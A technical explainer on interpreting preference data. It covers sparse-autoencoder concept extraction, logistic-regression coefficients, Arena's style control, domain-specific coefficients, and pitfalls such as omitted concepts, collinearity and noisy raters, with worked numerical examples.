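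The third check compares the autoencoder with Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses a language model to propose principles from preference pairs. The team took ten concepts from each method on each of five datasets and counted how many predicted choices after accounting for length. For the autoencoder, 43 of the 50 concepts did, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When concepts from both methods were put in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21, although Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, by 8 to 4.

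The two methods also found different kinds of concepts. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce general concepts, such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics", and did not identify Arena visitors' preference for headings, lists and bold type. Movva and colleagues suggest that the methods may be complementary, because each adds to the other's predictions.

### Comparing methods of extraction

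Principal component analysis, the standard statistical tool, can be used instead of a sparse autoencoder to reduce the 1,536 numbers to 32. It finds the direction along which the embedding differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. When Movva and colleagues applied the same naming and testing steps to the first 32 principal components, an average of 4.9 received a valid name, compared with 19.6 of the autoencoder's units and 12.7 of the 32 raw embedding entries that varied most.

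Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, ran a broader comparison, using the choices of language models instead of people. They combined 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash pick the better answer in each. The same judges saw all the pairs, so the researchers could train one autoencoder on the combined data, where Movva's team had trained a separate one for each dataset. They compared five methods, each of which produced 32 units:

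- The first applies principal component analysis to the embedding differences.
- The second trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences, with the same design as Movva's.
- The third trains a larger autoencoder with 128 units and selects 32 of them with Lasso, a regression that penalizes large coefficients and so reduces many of them to exactly zero.
- The fourth trains a neural network to predict the judge's choices from the embeddings of the prompt and the answers, and applies principal component analysis to the 32 numbers in its second-to-last layer.
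- The fifth trains a sparse autoencoder on that same layer.

For each method, Wedgwood and colleagues counted the units with a valid name and measured how well all 32 units together predicted the judge's choices. They measured prediction by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

| Method | Units with a valid name | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude | AUC, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
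| Principal components | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder with Lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised network, principal components | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised network, autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

(The last three methods use the judge's choices, so they give different units for each judge, hence the ranges.)

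The plain autoencoder's AUC is one or two hundredths lower than that of principal components, but it has more than four times as many nameable units (18 versus 4), a good trade for anyone who wants to read the result. Both counts are close to the averages that Movva's team found. However, the two studies share an embedding model, an autoencoder design and three datasets, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

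The supervised networks predict choices far better than the other methods, but almost none of their units make sense to a reader. For GPT-5.1, they beat guessing by 0.31, whereas the best of the other methods beat it by 0.13. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that choices are far from a simple weighted sum of embedding differences. They may be right, but the supervised networks also had the prompt, which the other methods did not, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the prompt and how much from the more flexible formula. The AUC figures also include units without a valid name, so the 18 named concepts alone might predict somewhat worse than 0.61.

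The method can find concepts that few people would have listed. In posts from Reddit's legal advice forum, Wedgwood and colleagues found a unit that contrasts formal legal or medical processes with self-help measures such as surveillance technology and lawsuits. They report that GPT-5.1 favors the formal processes much more than Reddit users do. This second finding needs caution because GPT-5.1 and the Reddit users agreed on only about 30% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. Either GPT-5.1 reliably prefers the comments that Reddit users vote down, or the labels were reversed. A reversal wouldn't affect the unit itself, because the autoencoder doesn't use the labels, but it would change the direction of every comparison.

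*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) instead measures how often each feature is active in the chosen answer and in the rejected one before subtracting. A feature counts as +1 if its frequency exceeds 1% only in the chosen answer, −1 if it does so only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. The score for a cluster of related features is the average of these values. For example, if three of five features exceed 1% only in the chosen answer and one does so only in the rejected answer, the cluster scores (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4.

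Measuring each answer before comparing them makes it possible to distinguish a pair in which both answers hedge heavily from a pair in which neither hedges. The difference in hedging frequency is about zero for both pairs, but the sum is larger when both answers hedge. An autoencoder that receives only the embedding difference can't tell these cases apart.

### Language models with built-in concepts

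The autoencoder and the naming step would both be unnecessary if the language model itself computed with named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes such a model, Steerling-8B, developed by Guide Labs. Before the model picks a token (a word or part of one), a concept module splits its internal state into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder, which sum to the original state. Each of the 33,732 named concepts gets an activation between 0 and 1 at every token.

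This does yield concept weights for a piece of text. During training, Madsen and colleagues combine the activations k of a concept at the tokens of a passage into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁) × (1 − k₂) × … × (1 − kₙ)

Subtracting such weights for one answer from those for another would give a difference vector. The paper uses the concepts only to explain and steer the model's own output, and the weights would need some adjustment before being used to compare answers. The formula gives higher values to longer texts. A concept with an activation of 0.01 at every token gets 0.78 over 150 tokens and 0.95 over 300, so the difference between a short answer and a long one would partly measure length. The concepts are also poorly suited to preference pairs, because about 33,600 of them concern subject matter, which two answers to the same prompt usually share,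 and only about 80 concern tone.

Madsen and colleagues also tested how well a language model names concepts. They showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked them to rate several names for it from 1 to 5, without saying where each name came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of different concepts with similar labels averaged 2.72. The ratings covered only 34 concepts, but they suggest that using a language model to write the names is not in itself a weakness.

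### Incomplete names and unstable units

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short phrase rarely captures the whole range of a unit's activations. GPT-5 bases the name on five pairs in which the unit is strongly active, but the answers may differ in some other way in pairs where it is weakly active. They recommend treating a name as a starting point and reading pairs from across the range of activations.

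Some names also combine several things. One unit on Community Alignment is named "omits social justice, environmental, and AI/data themes", and we can't tell from its coefficient which of these themes people minded. Many other names have the form "X instead of Y". If people favor anecdotes and encouragement over practical guidance, they may like the anecdotes and encouragement or dislike the guidance.

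Other concepts are missing because the embeddings don't represent them well. An embedding is unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so Movva's team and Wedgwood's team removed questions with a right answer, such as mathematics problems. Factual accuracy, which Go and colleagues could ask about directly, will seldom appear among concepts learned from embeddings, however much people care about it. The embeddings also leave out the prompt. On average this made little difference to predictions, but on HH-RLHF, Movva's team raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674 by including how the prompt and the answer relate.

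An autoencoder starts training from random values, and different starting values can lead it to learn different units. Madsen and colleagues cite 2026 research in which autoencoders trained on a language model's internal states learned different features when the random start changed. Movva and colleagues checked for this by training two autoencoders on HH-RLHF and matching each unit in one run to the unit with the most similar name in the other. They report that most units had a close counterpart. For example, "asks for more details or clarification instead of giving substantive advice" matched "asks clarifying questions instead of directly providing substantive information". They got similar results with a different embedding model.

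This is encouraging, but the test is lenient. Every unit has a nearest neighbor, and the published list for HH-RLHF has at least four concepts about asking for clarification, so a unit on that subject is easy to match even if the two runs divide the subject differently. The researchers also give examples of matches but no overall match rate. One example, from the test with the other embedding model, pairs declining to give instructions for a harmful or rude action with a different concept, answering briefly and without detail.

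Units from separate datasets are even harder to compare, because each autoencoder learns its own. To compare five datasets, Movva and colleagues went back to scoring with a language model. They chose 12 fairly general concepts and had GPT-5 mini judge which answer in a pair showed more of each concept, using 10,000 pairs from each dataset.

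## Fitting the logistic regression

Each preference pair becomes a difference vector and a record of which text the person chose, whether the concepts come from a researcher, a language model or a sparse autoencoder. Logistic regression then finds the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable.

### Why only differences count

Let c₁(A) be text A's score on the first concept, c₂(A) its score on the second, and so on, so that A's overall score is w₁ × c₁(A) + w₂ × c₂(A) + … Text B's score uses the same coefficients. Subtracting it from A's and collecting the terms for each concept gives the log-odds:

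log-odds of A = w₁ × (c₁(A) − c₁(B)) + w₂ × (c₂(A) − c₂(B)) + …

A hypothetical profile has coefficients of 0.6 for formatting, −0.4 for hedging and 0.2 for warmth. Text A has one unit more formatting than text B, one unit less hedging and the same warmth, so the difference vector is (+1, −1, 0). The log-odds are 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.0, which the logistic function converts to a 73% chance that the person chooses A. If B instead had one unit more formatting than A and nothing else changed, the log-odds would be −0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = −0.2, and the chance of choosing A would fall to 45%.

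Anything the two texts share, including the prompt, cancels in the subtraction. If someone marks every medical answer down by two points, the difference stays the same, so adding "the question is medical" to the list of concepts doesn't help. The prompt can matter only through an interaction, a term that multiplies a property of the prompt by a concept. If p is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others, we can add v × p × c₁ to each text's score. Formatting then has a coefficient of w₁ for ordinary questions and w₁ + v for medical ones. Calderon and colleagues use a crude interaction when they set a difference to 0 because the concept is irrelevant to the question, which has the same effect as setting the coefficient to 0 for that question.

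Swapping A and B reverses the sign of every difference. In the example, the vector becomes (−1, +1, 0), the log-odds become −1.0 and the chance becomes 27%, which is 100% minus 73%. A model built only from differences therefore can't represent a habit of picking the text on the left. For that it needs an intercept, a constant added to the log-odds of every pair. With an intercept of 0.2, if the two texts were identical, the one on the left would win 55% of the time because of its position alone.

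Movva and colleagues randomly shuffle the order of the texts in each pair but still include an intercept, which should therefore be close to zero. Calderon and colleagues omit the intercept and add a mirrored copy of every training pair, with the differences and the outcome reversed. Each copy has the same loss as its original, so the copies add no information about the coefficients, but they make the average predicted chance exactly 50%.

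Position bias can also affect only part of a dataset. In March 2026, Arena began converting a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, people in these battles favored the model on the left and models from the same organization as the one used earlier in the chat. Arena added a feature for each bias to its regression. The feature for the left-side bias works as an intercept that applies only to these battles.

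### Estimating one coefficient by hand

Suppose 100 pairs each contain one formatted and one unformatted text, and people choose the formatted text 60 times. If we always label the formatted text A, all the differences are +1, and for every pair the model predicts the same chance that people choose A, P = 1/(1 + e^−w). When the coefficient w is 0, the average loss is 0.693. When w is 1, the average loss is 0.713, which is worse because the model now overestimates how often people choose the formatted text.

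The lowest loss lies in between. The slope of the average loss at any w is P − 0.6, so the loss stops falling when P reaches 0.6, the share of choices that formatting actually won. The odds are then 60/40, so the coefficient is ln(60/40) = 0.41 and the average loss is 0.673.

The standard error measures how much this estimate would typically vary if we collected another 100 choices. For a single concept with differences of +1 or −1, it is

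standard error = 1 / √(n × P × (1 − P)) = 1 / √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.20

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, from just above 0 to about 0.8. This corresponds to win rates from 50% to 69%, so 100 pairs are barely enough to show that people like formatting at all. If the formatted text won 600 of 1,000 pairs, the coefficient would still be 0.41, but the standard error would fall to about 0.06 and the interval for the win rate would narrow to between 57% and 63%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so ten times as many pairs make it about three times smaller.

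In this formula, n includes only the pairs in which the concept differs. For example, when both texts are equally formatted, the model predicts 50% whatever the formatting coefficient is, so the pair provides no evidence about it. A concept that differs in 4% of 10,000 pairs has 400 informative pairs, so its coefficient has a standard error of about 0.10.

With several concepts, the regression has to satisfy one equation for each. If y is 1 when the person chose A and 0 when they chose B, the equation for a concept is

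sum over all pairs of (difference in the concept) × (y − predicted chance of A) = 0

In the formatting example, this gives 60 − 100P = 0. In general, no formula solves the equations, so a computer adjusts the coefficients step by step. Unless some concept is an exact combination of others, the loss has a single lowest point, so two researchers with the same data and settings get the same coefficients. This isn't true of neural networks, including the sparse autoencoders that supply some of the concepts.

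Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the pairs, refitting the regression each time and measuring how much the coefficients vary. Arena did this until July 2025, then switched to a formula and found that the intervals hardly changed.

The outcome has to be a win or a loss, so ties need separate treatment. Movva and colleagues use ties to train the autoencoder but leave them out of the regression. In PRISM, where participants ranked four answers, they keep only the pair of best and worst answers and treat the other pairs as ties. People are probably more consistent about such extremes than about close calls, so the PRISM coefficients may be larger than if the regression included every pair.

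### Standardizing the concepts

The size of a coefficient depends on the unit in which its concept is measured. If each extra word adds 0.002 to the log-odds, the coefficient is 0.002 for length in words and 0.2 for length in hundreds of words, although the preference is the same. Researchers therefore usually standardize each concept, rescaling it to a standard deviation of 1.

Go and colleagues divided the scores of single answers by their standard deviation before subtracting them, while Movva and colleagues divide the differences by theirs, so that one unit is a typical difference between two texts. If the two answers' scores have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of their difference is √(2(1 − r)) times that of a single score. The two units are equal when r = 0.5, but when r = 0.9 a typical difference is only 0.45 of a score unit. A coefficient per score unit is then more than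 twice as large as one per typical difference.

Standardized coefficients can also mislead about rare concepts. Suppose a concept has differences of +1 or −1 in 4% of pairs and 0 in the rest. Its standard deviation is √0.04 = 0.2. If a text with the concept gains 0.5 in log-odds, the standardized coefficient is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A concept that differs in 64% of pairs has a standard deviation of 0.8, so a gain of 0.25 in log-odds gives a standardized coefficient of 0.2. The rare concept has twice the effect in the pairs where it differs, but its standardized coefficient is half as large. Movva and colleagues rank concepts by standardized coefficients, which favors common ones. This is reasonable for explaining a whole dataset, but less so for finding out what people dislike most.

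### Penalties on large coefficients

If the formatted text had won all 100 pairs, the regression would have no finite answer, because every increase in the coefficient would bring the predictions closer to 100% and lower the loss. Overfitting, a milder version of this problem, is common when a regression has many concepts and few pairs. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the loss, either the one in Lasso (L1) or the one in ridge regression (L2):

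L1: average loss + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

L2: average loss + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with 60 wins out of 100, an L1 penalty moves the best prediction from P = 0.6 to P = 0.6 − λ. A λ of 0.05 lowers P to 0.55 and shrinks the coefficient from 0.41 to 0.20. At a λ of 0.1 or more, the coefficient is exactly zero and the concept disappears from the profile. An L2 penalty with a λ of 0.1 reduces the coefficient to about 0.22, and even a λ of 1 only reduces it to 0.04.

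An L1 penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero. This produces short profiles, which are easier to read, though a zero may only mean that the evidence was too weak to outweigh the penalty. An L2 penalty keeps every concept. It is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any choices, that the coefficients follow a bell curve around zero, with a narrower curve for a stronger penalty. Movva and colleagues use an L2 penalty in this way for the coefficients of individual annotators, from whom they have few choices each.

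Researchers generally choose λ by cross-validation. They split the training pairs into, say, five parts, fit the regression on four, predict the choices in the fifth, and repeat this for each part. They keep the λ with the best predictions, though it need not give the most accurate coefficients. Any penalty pulls coefficients towards zero, and the standard error formula above no longer applies. A penalty also makes standardizing more important. The coefficient on length is a hundred times smaller when length is measured in words than when it is measured in hundreds of words, so without standardizing, the choice of unit would determine how much the penalty shrinks it.

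### One concept at a time or all together

Movva and colleagues fit a separate regression for each concept and include only one other property of the texts, the difference in word count:

log-odds of A = intercept + w × (concept activation) + g × (length difference)

Length is a control, a property that researchers include so that its effect doesn't end up in the coefficient they care about. Here is how it works on 1,000 invented pairs in which only one text is formatted:

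| | Pairs | Formatted text wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatted text is longer | 800 | 560 (70%) | 0.85 |
| Formatted text is shorter | 200 | 80 (40%) | −0.41 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 640 (64%) | 0.58 |

Without controlling for length, the coefficient for formatting is 0.58. To control for it, we add a length variable, scored +1 if the formatted text is longer and −1 if it is shorter. Let w be the coefficient for formatting and g the coefficient for length. The formatted text is longer in the first row, so w + g = 0.85, and shorter in the second, so w − g = −0.41. Adding the two equations gives w = 0.22, and subtracting them gives g = 0.63. The coefficient for formatting falls from 0.58 to 0.22, so more than half of the apparent preference for formatting was a preference for length.

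A joint regression controls for all the other concepts when it estimates each concept's coefficient, so that coefficient can change when a researcher extends the list. Fitting a separate regression for each concept avoids this, but two overlapping concepts can then both get credit for the same preference. The strengths that Findeis and colleagues calculate have the same problem. Movva and colleagues rank concepts by their coefficients from separate regressions, and fit all the concepts together to predict choices or to check whether the top ten in a dataset are redundant.

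They apply the Bonferroni correction here, as they did when testing the names. For the 22 named concepts on Arena, they require p < 0.0023, which is 0.05 divided by 22.

### Odds ratios and win-rate changes

Few people think in log-odds, so we convert each coefficient to an odds ratio by raising *e* to the power of the coefficient. The coefficient for formatting is 0.6, so one more unit of formatting multiplies the odds by e^0.6 = 1.82. Odds of 3, for example, become 5.46.

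Movva and colleagues write in their October 2025 paper that such an increase "multiplies the log-odds" by this number, which is a slip. The increase multiplies the odds by this number and adds the coefficient to the log-odds. If it multiplied the log-odds, no concept could tip an even choice, because the log-odds of an even choice are 0 and would stay 0.

Odds ratios still don't tell us how many choices a concept changes. For that, Movva and colleagues calculate a win-rate change in four steps:

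1. They keep only the pairs in which the concept is active and replace its activation with 1 if A has more of it and 0 if B does.
2. They fit the regression again, with the length difference as a control.
3. For every pair, they calculate the predicted chance of A twice, first as if A had more of the concept and then as if B did, with the actual length difference both times.
4. They subtract the second chance from the first and average the results.

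The average is necessary because the same coefficient has different effects in different pairs. Suppose the new coefficient is 0.8. In a pair where the other terms sum to −0.4, A's chance rises from 40% to 60%, a gain of 20 percentage points. In a pair where A is much longer and the other terms sum to +2, its chance rises from 88% to 94%, a gain of 6 points. Averaged over these two pairs, the win-rate change is 13 points. The win-rate change therefore depends on the pairs in the dataset as well as on people's tastes.

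This number compares A having the concept with B having it, so it is easy to misread by a factor of two. On Arena, Movva and colleagues report a win-rate change of +19 points for headings, lists and bold type. If the order of the answers makes no difference, the formatted answer wins about 59.5% of the time and the other about 40.5%, a 19-point difference. Formatting therefore adds about 9.5 points compared with an even choice.

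Calderon and colleagues use a third measure, lift, the relative increase in the predicted chance when a concept's difference grows by one unit. For example, an increase from 50% to 52.5% is a lift of 5%. For a small coefficient w and a current chance P, the lift is approximately (1 − P) × w. The mirrored copies in their data make the average P one half, so the average lift is about w/2, or 50 × w percent. The approximation works for their models because all the coefficients are below 0.25.

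For the profile at the start of this section, and a pair that is otherwise even, the measures compare as follows:

| | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Chance with one unit more | Approximate lift | Win-rate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 0.6 | 1.82 | 65% | +30% | +29 points |
| Hedging | −0.4 | 0.67 | 40% | −20% | −20 points |
| Warmth | 0.2 | 1.22 | 55% | +10% | +10 points |

The last two columns nearly agree, but only by coincidence. Both double the 15-point gain for formatting, for different reasons. The lift divides the gain by a starting chance of 50%, while the win-rate change comes from moving the formatting from one text to the other, which is a change of two units.

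### Style control on Arena

Arena's main purpose is to rank chatbots, and its basic regression has no concepts at all. For each battle, the model on the left gets a +1, the model on the right a −1 and all other models a 0, and the fitted coefficients are the models' strengths. A model can gain in this ranking by writing longer, more heavily formatted answers. LMSYS, the research group that started the site, therefore added style to the regression in August 2024:

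log-odds of A = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + g₁ × (length difference) + g₂ × (difference in headers) + …

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes four style features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS calculates the relative difference between the two answers, (A − B)/(A + B), and then normalizes it. The same 20-token gap therefore gives a larger relative difference between short answers than between long ones. It is 0.33 for 40 tokens against 20, and 0.02 for 520 against 500.

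In April 2025 the site tried a longer list, which LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports. It adds the number of emojis and the answer's tone, which a Gemini model sorted into five categories from "very negative" to "very positive". The published style coefficients are:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, 2024 | 0.267 | | | |
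| Formatting only, 2024 | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and formatting, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length, formatting, emojis and tone, 2025 | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

Length has the largest effect. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers. Emojis have almost no effect (−0.004), and the coefficients for tone range from −0.043 for "negative" to 0.029 for "very positive".

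Style control can change the ranking. Suppose one chatbot beats another in 56% of their battles, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.24, and its answers are always one unit longer. The 2024 length coefficient is 0.249, so after style control the two chatbots are roughly tied. In the actual ranking, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

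These coefficients for formatting are small next to the +19 points that Movva and colleagues found on the same site, also with a control for length. An answer that leads by one unit on lists, headers and bold type together gains 0.074 in log-odds, for a win rate of about 52%. Some of the discrepancy comes from units. One unit here is a typical difference in, for example, the number of headers, while the +19 points is for an answer with headings, lists and bold type against one with none. The data also come from different periods.

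Another likely reason is that the LMSYS regression includes the identity of the models. If a strong model nearly always uses headings, the regression can attribute its wins to the model, and the style coefficients depend mostly on how each model's formatting varies from answer to answer. The regression of Movva and colleagues omits model identity, so its formatting coefficients may partly reflect other strengths of the models that use that formatting. The published figures don't show how much each reason contributes.

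The coefficients for tone also look tiny beside the raw results, in which "very positive" answers beat "negative" ones 78% of the time (log-odds of 1.28). The raw figure has no controls, so it includes any tendency of cheerful answers to be longer or to come from better models. If LMArena normalized the tone categories like the other features, the earlier explanation about rare concepts is another reason their coefficients are small.

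Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the software behind all the site's leaderboards, which anyone can download. The software includes the plain Bradley-Terry model and an extension for additional features such as style. But in August 2025 Arena made the plain model the default for answers based on web searches, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists loading time as a further control, presumably because people may rate a slow answer lower whatever it contains.

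### Shared and domain-specific coefficients

Arena's exception for web searches is an example of a general problem. People may want different things from a legal answer and a recipe, so one set of coefficients for all subjects can be wrong for each of them. Fitting every subject separately avoids this, but leaves fewer pairs for each regression and provides no coefficients for a new subject. Calderon and colleagues combine the two approaches. They treat their eight collections of preference pairs as domains and write the coefficients for domain d as

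coefficients in domain d = b + s(d)

Here b lists the coefficients that all domains share, and s(d) lists the deviations from them for domain d. These deviations are a form of interaction, since the domain is a property of the prompt. If clarity has a shared coefficient of 0.10 and a deviation of −0.06 for legal questions, its coefficient for legal questions is 0.04. Its lift for those questions is 2%, the sum of 5% from the shared coefficient and −3% from the legal deviation.

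Only the 75 concepts that came up in at least half of the domains can have a shared coefficient. A domain can have deviations for these, and also coefficients for concepts of its own, 92 on average. That makes about 1,400 possible coefficients for 2,800 training pairs, far too many to fit without penalties. The method looks for the b and s(d) that minimize

sum over domains of [loss with b + s(d) + α × loss with b alone] + λ_b × (sum of |b|) + λ_s × (sum of all |s(d)|)

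The first loss measures how well the model predicts choices when it is given the domain. The second measures how well the shared coefficients predict choices without the deviations, which is how the model has to predict choices in a new domain. The second loss has weight α = 1/8, one divided by the number of domains. The last two terms are L1 penalties, and cross-validation sets their strengths.

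To test whether each part is useful, Calderon and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. The first has only shared coefficients, and the second fits each domain separately. The third has shared and domain-specific coefficients but sets α to 0, so nothing makes the shared ones predict well on their own. To measure accuracy within domains, they trained on all eight domains and tested on other pairs from the same domains, averaging over 25 random splits. To measure accuracy across domains, they trained on seven and tested on the eighth. The table shows the results that use direct comparisons as concept scores, first averaged over all 12 sources of choices and then for human choices alone.

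| | All sources, within | All sources, across | Humans, within | Humans, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 78.4% | 77.2% | 65.5% | 62.9% |
| Shared coefficients only | 77.7% | 77.0% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| Separate model for each domain | 77.9% | – | 63.6% | – |
| Both kinds, α = 0 | 78.3% | 75.9% | 65.1% | 62.1% |

The full model has the best average in both settings, but the margins are small. The second loss clearly helps, adding 1.3 points across domains without reducing performance within them. The deviations add only 0.7 points on average but 3.2 points for human choices, which suggests that people's preferences vary more from subject to subject than those of the language models and reward models that make up the other 11 sources. But the human figures come from only 3,200 pairs, so a difference of half a point could easily be due to chance.

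The split between b and s(d) also depends heavily on the penalties. In one set of fits to human choices, Calderon and colleagues varied λ_s and left the other settings alone:

| λ_s | Shared coefficients that are not zero | Average number of deviations per domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 11 | 53 |
| 1/64 | 18 | 27 |
| 1/32 | 21 | 7 |
| 1/16 | 25 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 26 | 0 |

For the same choices, preferences look mostly specific to a subject with a weak penalty and entirely general with a strong one. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are sensitive to these settings, but report that the concepts with the largest coefficients stay roughly the same. Readers can therefore put some trust in those concepts, but much less in the number of concepts in a profile or in a claim that a preference is universal.

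## What a fitted coefficient does and does not show

If formatting has a coefficient of 0.6, we can predict choices better when we know which text is more formatted. This doesn't show that people value formatting. Movva and colleagues say in a footnote that they can't be sure their concepts affect people's choices, only that the two are correlated. Calderon and colleagues also list as a limitation that their method isn't causal.

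A developer can use coefficients that show only correlation to predict what a reward model will learn, because the model can learn any property that predicts the choices in its training data, whether or not the property caused them. A developer who adds headings to a chatbot's answers so that people will prefer them needs evidence of causation, because the change works only if headings cause people to choose an answer. The claim that people value headings is stronger still, since people can respond to something without caring about it.

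### Concepts missing from the regression

Suppose that people care only about length, with a coefficient of 1, and ignore formatting. The longer text then wins 73% of the time. If the formatted text is the longer one in 80% of pairs, the formatted text wins 73% of those pairs and 27% of the others, or 63.9% overall. A regression with formatting as its only concept gives formatting a coefficient of ln(63.9/36.1) = 0.57, although its true weight is 0.

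Collecting more pairs doesn't correct the error caused by leaving a concept out of the model, and the confidence interval doesn't reflect that error because it accounts only for sampling error. With 10,000 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.61, so an analyst would be very sure of a preference that doesn't exist.

Controlling for length removes the error, but we can only control for what someone has thought of and measured. For anything else, we can work out how strong its effect would have to be to produce a given coefficient. The table shows the coefficient that a concept with no effect of its own would get from an omitted concept, depending on how often the two favor the same text.

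| Coefficient of the omitted concept | Same text in 60% of pairs | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 1.42 |

On Arena, the formatted answer wins about 59.5% of the time after Movva and colleagues control for length, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.38. An unmeasured concept would produce nearly all of this advantage if it had a coefficient of 1 and favored the formatted answer in 70% of pairs. Thoroughness might be such a concept, if the stronger chatbots both give more thorough answers and use more headings.

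Adding concepts to a regression can also hide a real effect. Suppose people choose the more helpful answer, helpfulness has a coefficient of 1, and each extra unit of detail makes an answer half a unit more helpful. Adding a unit of detail then raises the log-odds that an answer is chosen by 0.5. But a regression that includes both concepts gives detail a coefficient near 0, because detail makes no further difference between two equally helpful answers. Go and colleagues' list has this problem because it includes both "helpfulness" and "sufficient detail". We should control for features that merely accompany a concept, but not for its effects. When we measure the effect of headings, length can be either, since long answers tend to have more headings and headings also add words.

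### Concepts that rise and fall together

Even with a complete list of concepts, a model can't reliably separate the effects of two concepts that almost always favor the same text. Suppose that "readable" and "easy to understand" each have a true coefficient of 0.2 and favor the same text in 975 of 1,000 pairs. Only the other 25 pairs help separate their effects, so each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.20, compared with 0.06 if the concepts were unrelated. One sample of pairs might give coefficients of 0.45 and −0.05, and the next 0.05 and 0.35. Their sum is much more stable, with a standard error of about 0.06. We can therefore say that people prefer clear answers, but not how much each concept contributes to that preference.

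Lists of plausible concepts often overlap this much. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) represented eleven named concepts as directions in an embedding space and calculated their effective rank, which is 11 if all the directions are at right angles and approaches 1 as they line up. The effective rank was 3.48 for all eleven concepts and only 1.54 for five concepts related to quality. The directions for "safety" and "values" were almost the same. For a later test that needed distinct concepts, the researchers kept only one of the five quality concepts.

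Merging overlapping concepts in this way is the simplest remedy, and it need not make predictions worse. Go and colleagues picked good answers about as often with six of their 14 concepts as with all 14 (75.4% and 74.2%, with Claude as the judge). If the difference between two concepts matters, researchers have to collect pairs in which the two concepts favor different texts.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe an extreme form of the problem, which arises when a model is fitted directly to embeddings. In their experiments, a person makes 20 choices and every text has an embedding of 4,096 numbers. If a vector is at right angles to all 20 embedding differences, adding it to the fitted weights doesn't change the predictions for those pairs, but it can change the predictions for new pairs. There are at least 4,076 independent vectors of this kind, so the choices alone can't determine the weights.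 A penalty on large weights selects a single solution, but it spreads the credit over everything that differed between the texts, relevant or not.

Their remedy is to allow only ten named directions. In two experiments, one on moral dilemmas and one on movies, they predicted each choice from the same person's other choices. Among participants who saw no concept names, the named directions beat ten random ones by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on movies. This suggests that the names point to differences that matter to people. However, the first ten principal components, which have no names, predicted about as well on movies and only somewhat worse on dilemmas. Good predictions therefore don't show that a viewer was thinking of "emotional depth". People's approval of a profile doesn't show this either, since in one condition participants preferred profiles that predicted no better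 than the alternative.

### Noisy choosers get smaller coefficients

The size of a coefficient depends on how consistently people choose, as well as on what they like. Suppose a group of careful readers has coefficients of 1.2 for concrete detail and 0.6 for formatting. A second group has the same tastes but picks at random half the time, perhaps because its members are in a hurry. If the texts in each pair differ in only one of the two concepts, the second group's coefficients will be 0.55 and 0.29. Someone comparing the two profiles might wrongly conclude that the second group cares only about half as much about both concepts.

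Leaving a concept out of the regression has a similar effect, even when it is unrelated to the concepts included. Suppose that formatting has a coefficient of 1 and that an omitted concept, with a coefficient of 2, favors the formatted text in half of the pairs and the unformatted text in the other half. The formatted text wins 95% of the time in the first half and 27% in the second, or 61% overall. A regression on formatting alone therefore gives formatting a coefficient of 0.45 instead of 1. Carina Mood's 2010 article *Logistic Regression* explains this problem and warns against comparing log-odds or odds ratios between groups as if they measured the same thing.

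One remedy is to compare ratios of coefficients. Detail counts for 2.0 times as much as formatting in the careful group and 1.9 times as much in the hurried one, which correctly suggests that the groups have nearly identical tastes. Ratios are unreliable, though, if the denominator is close to zero.

Another remedy is to compare win-rate changes, which are not distorted by unrelated missing concepts. In the example with the missing concept, formatting changes the win rate by 22 points whether or not the regression includes the other concept. But the change is still smaller for the hurried group than for the careful one (15 points against 29), because formatting actually affects fewer of the hurried group's choices. Win-rate changes are better for measuring how much a concept affects a group's choices, and ratios are better for finding what the group cares about most.

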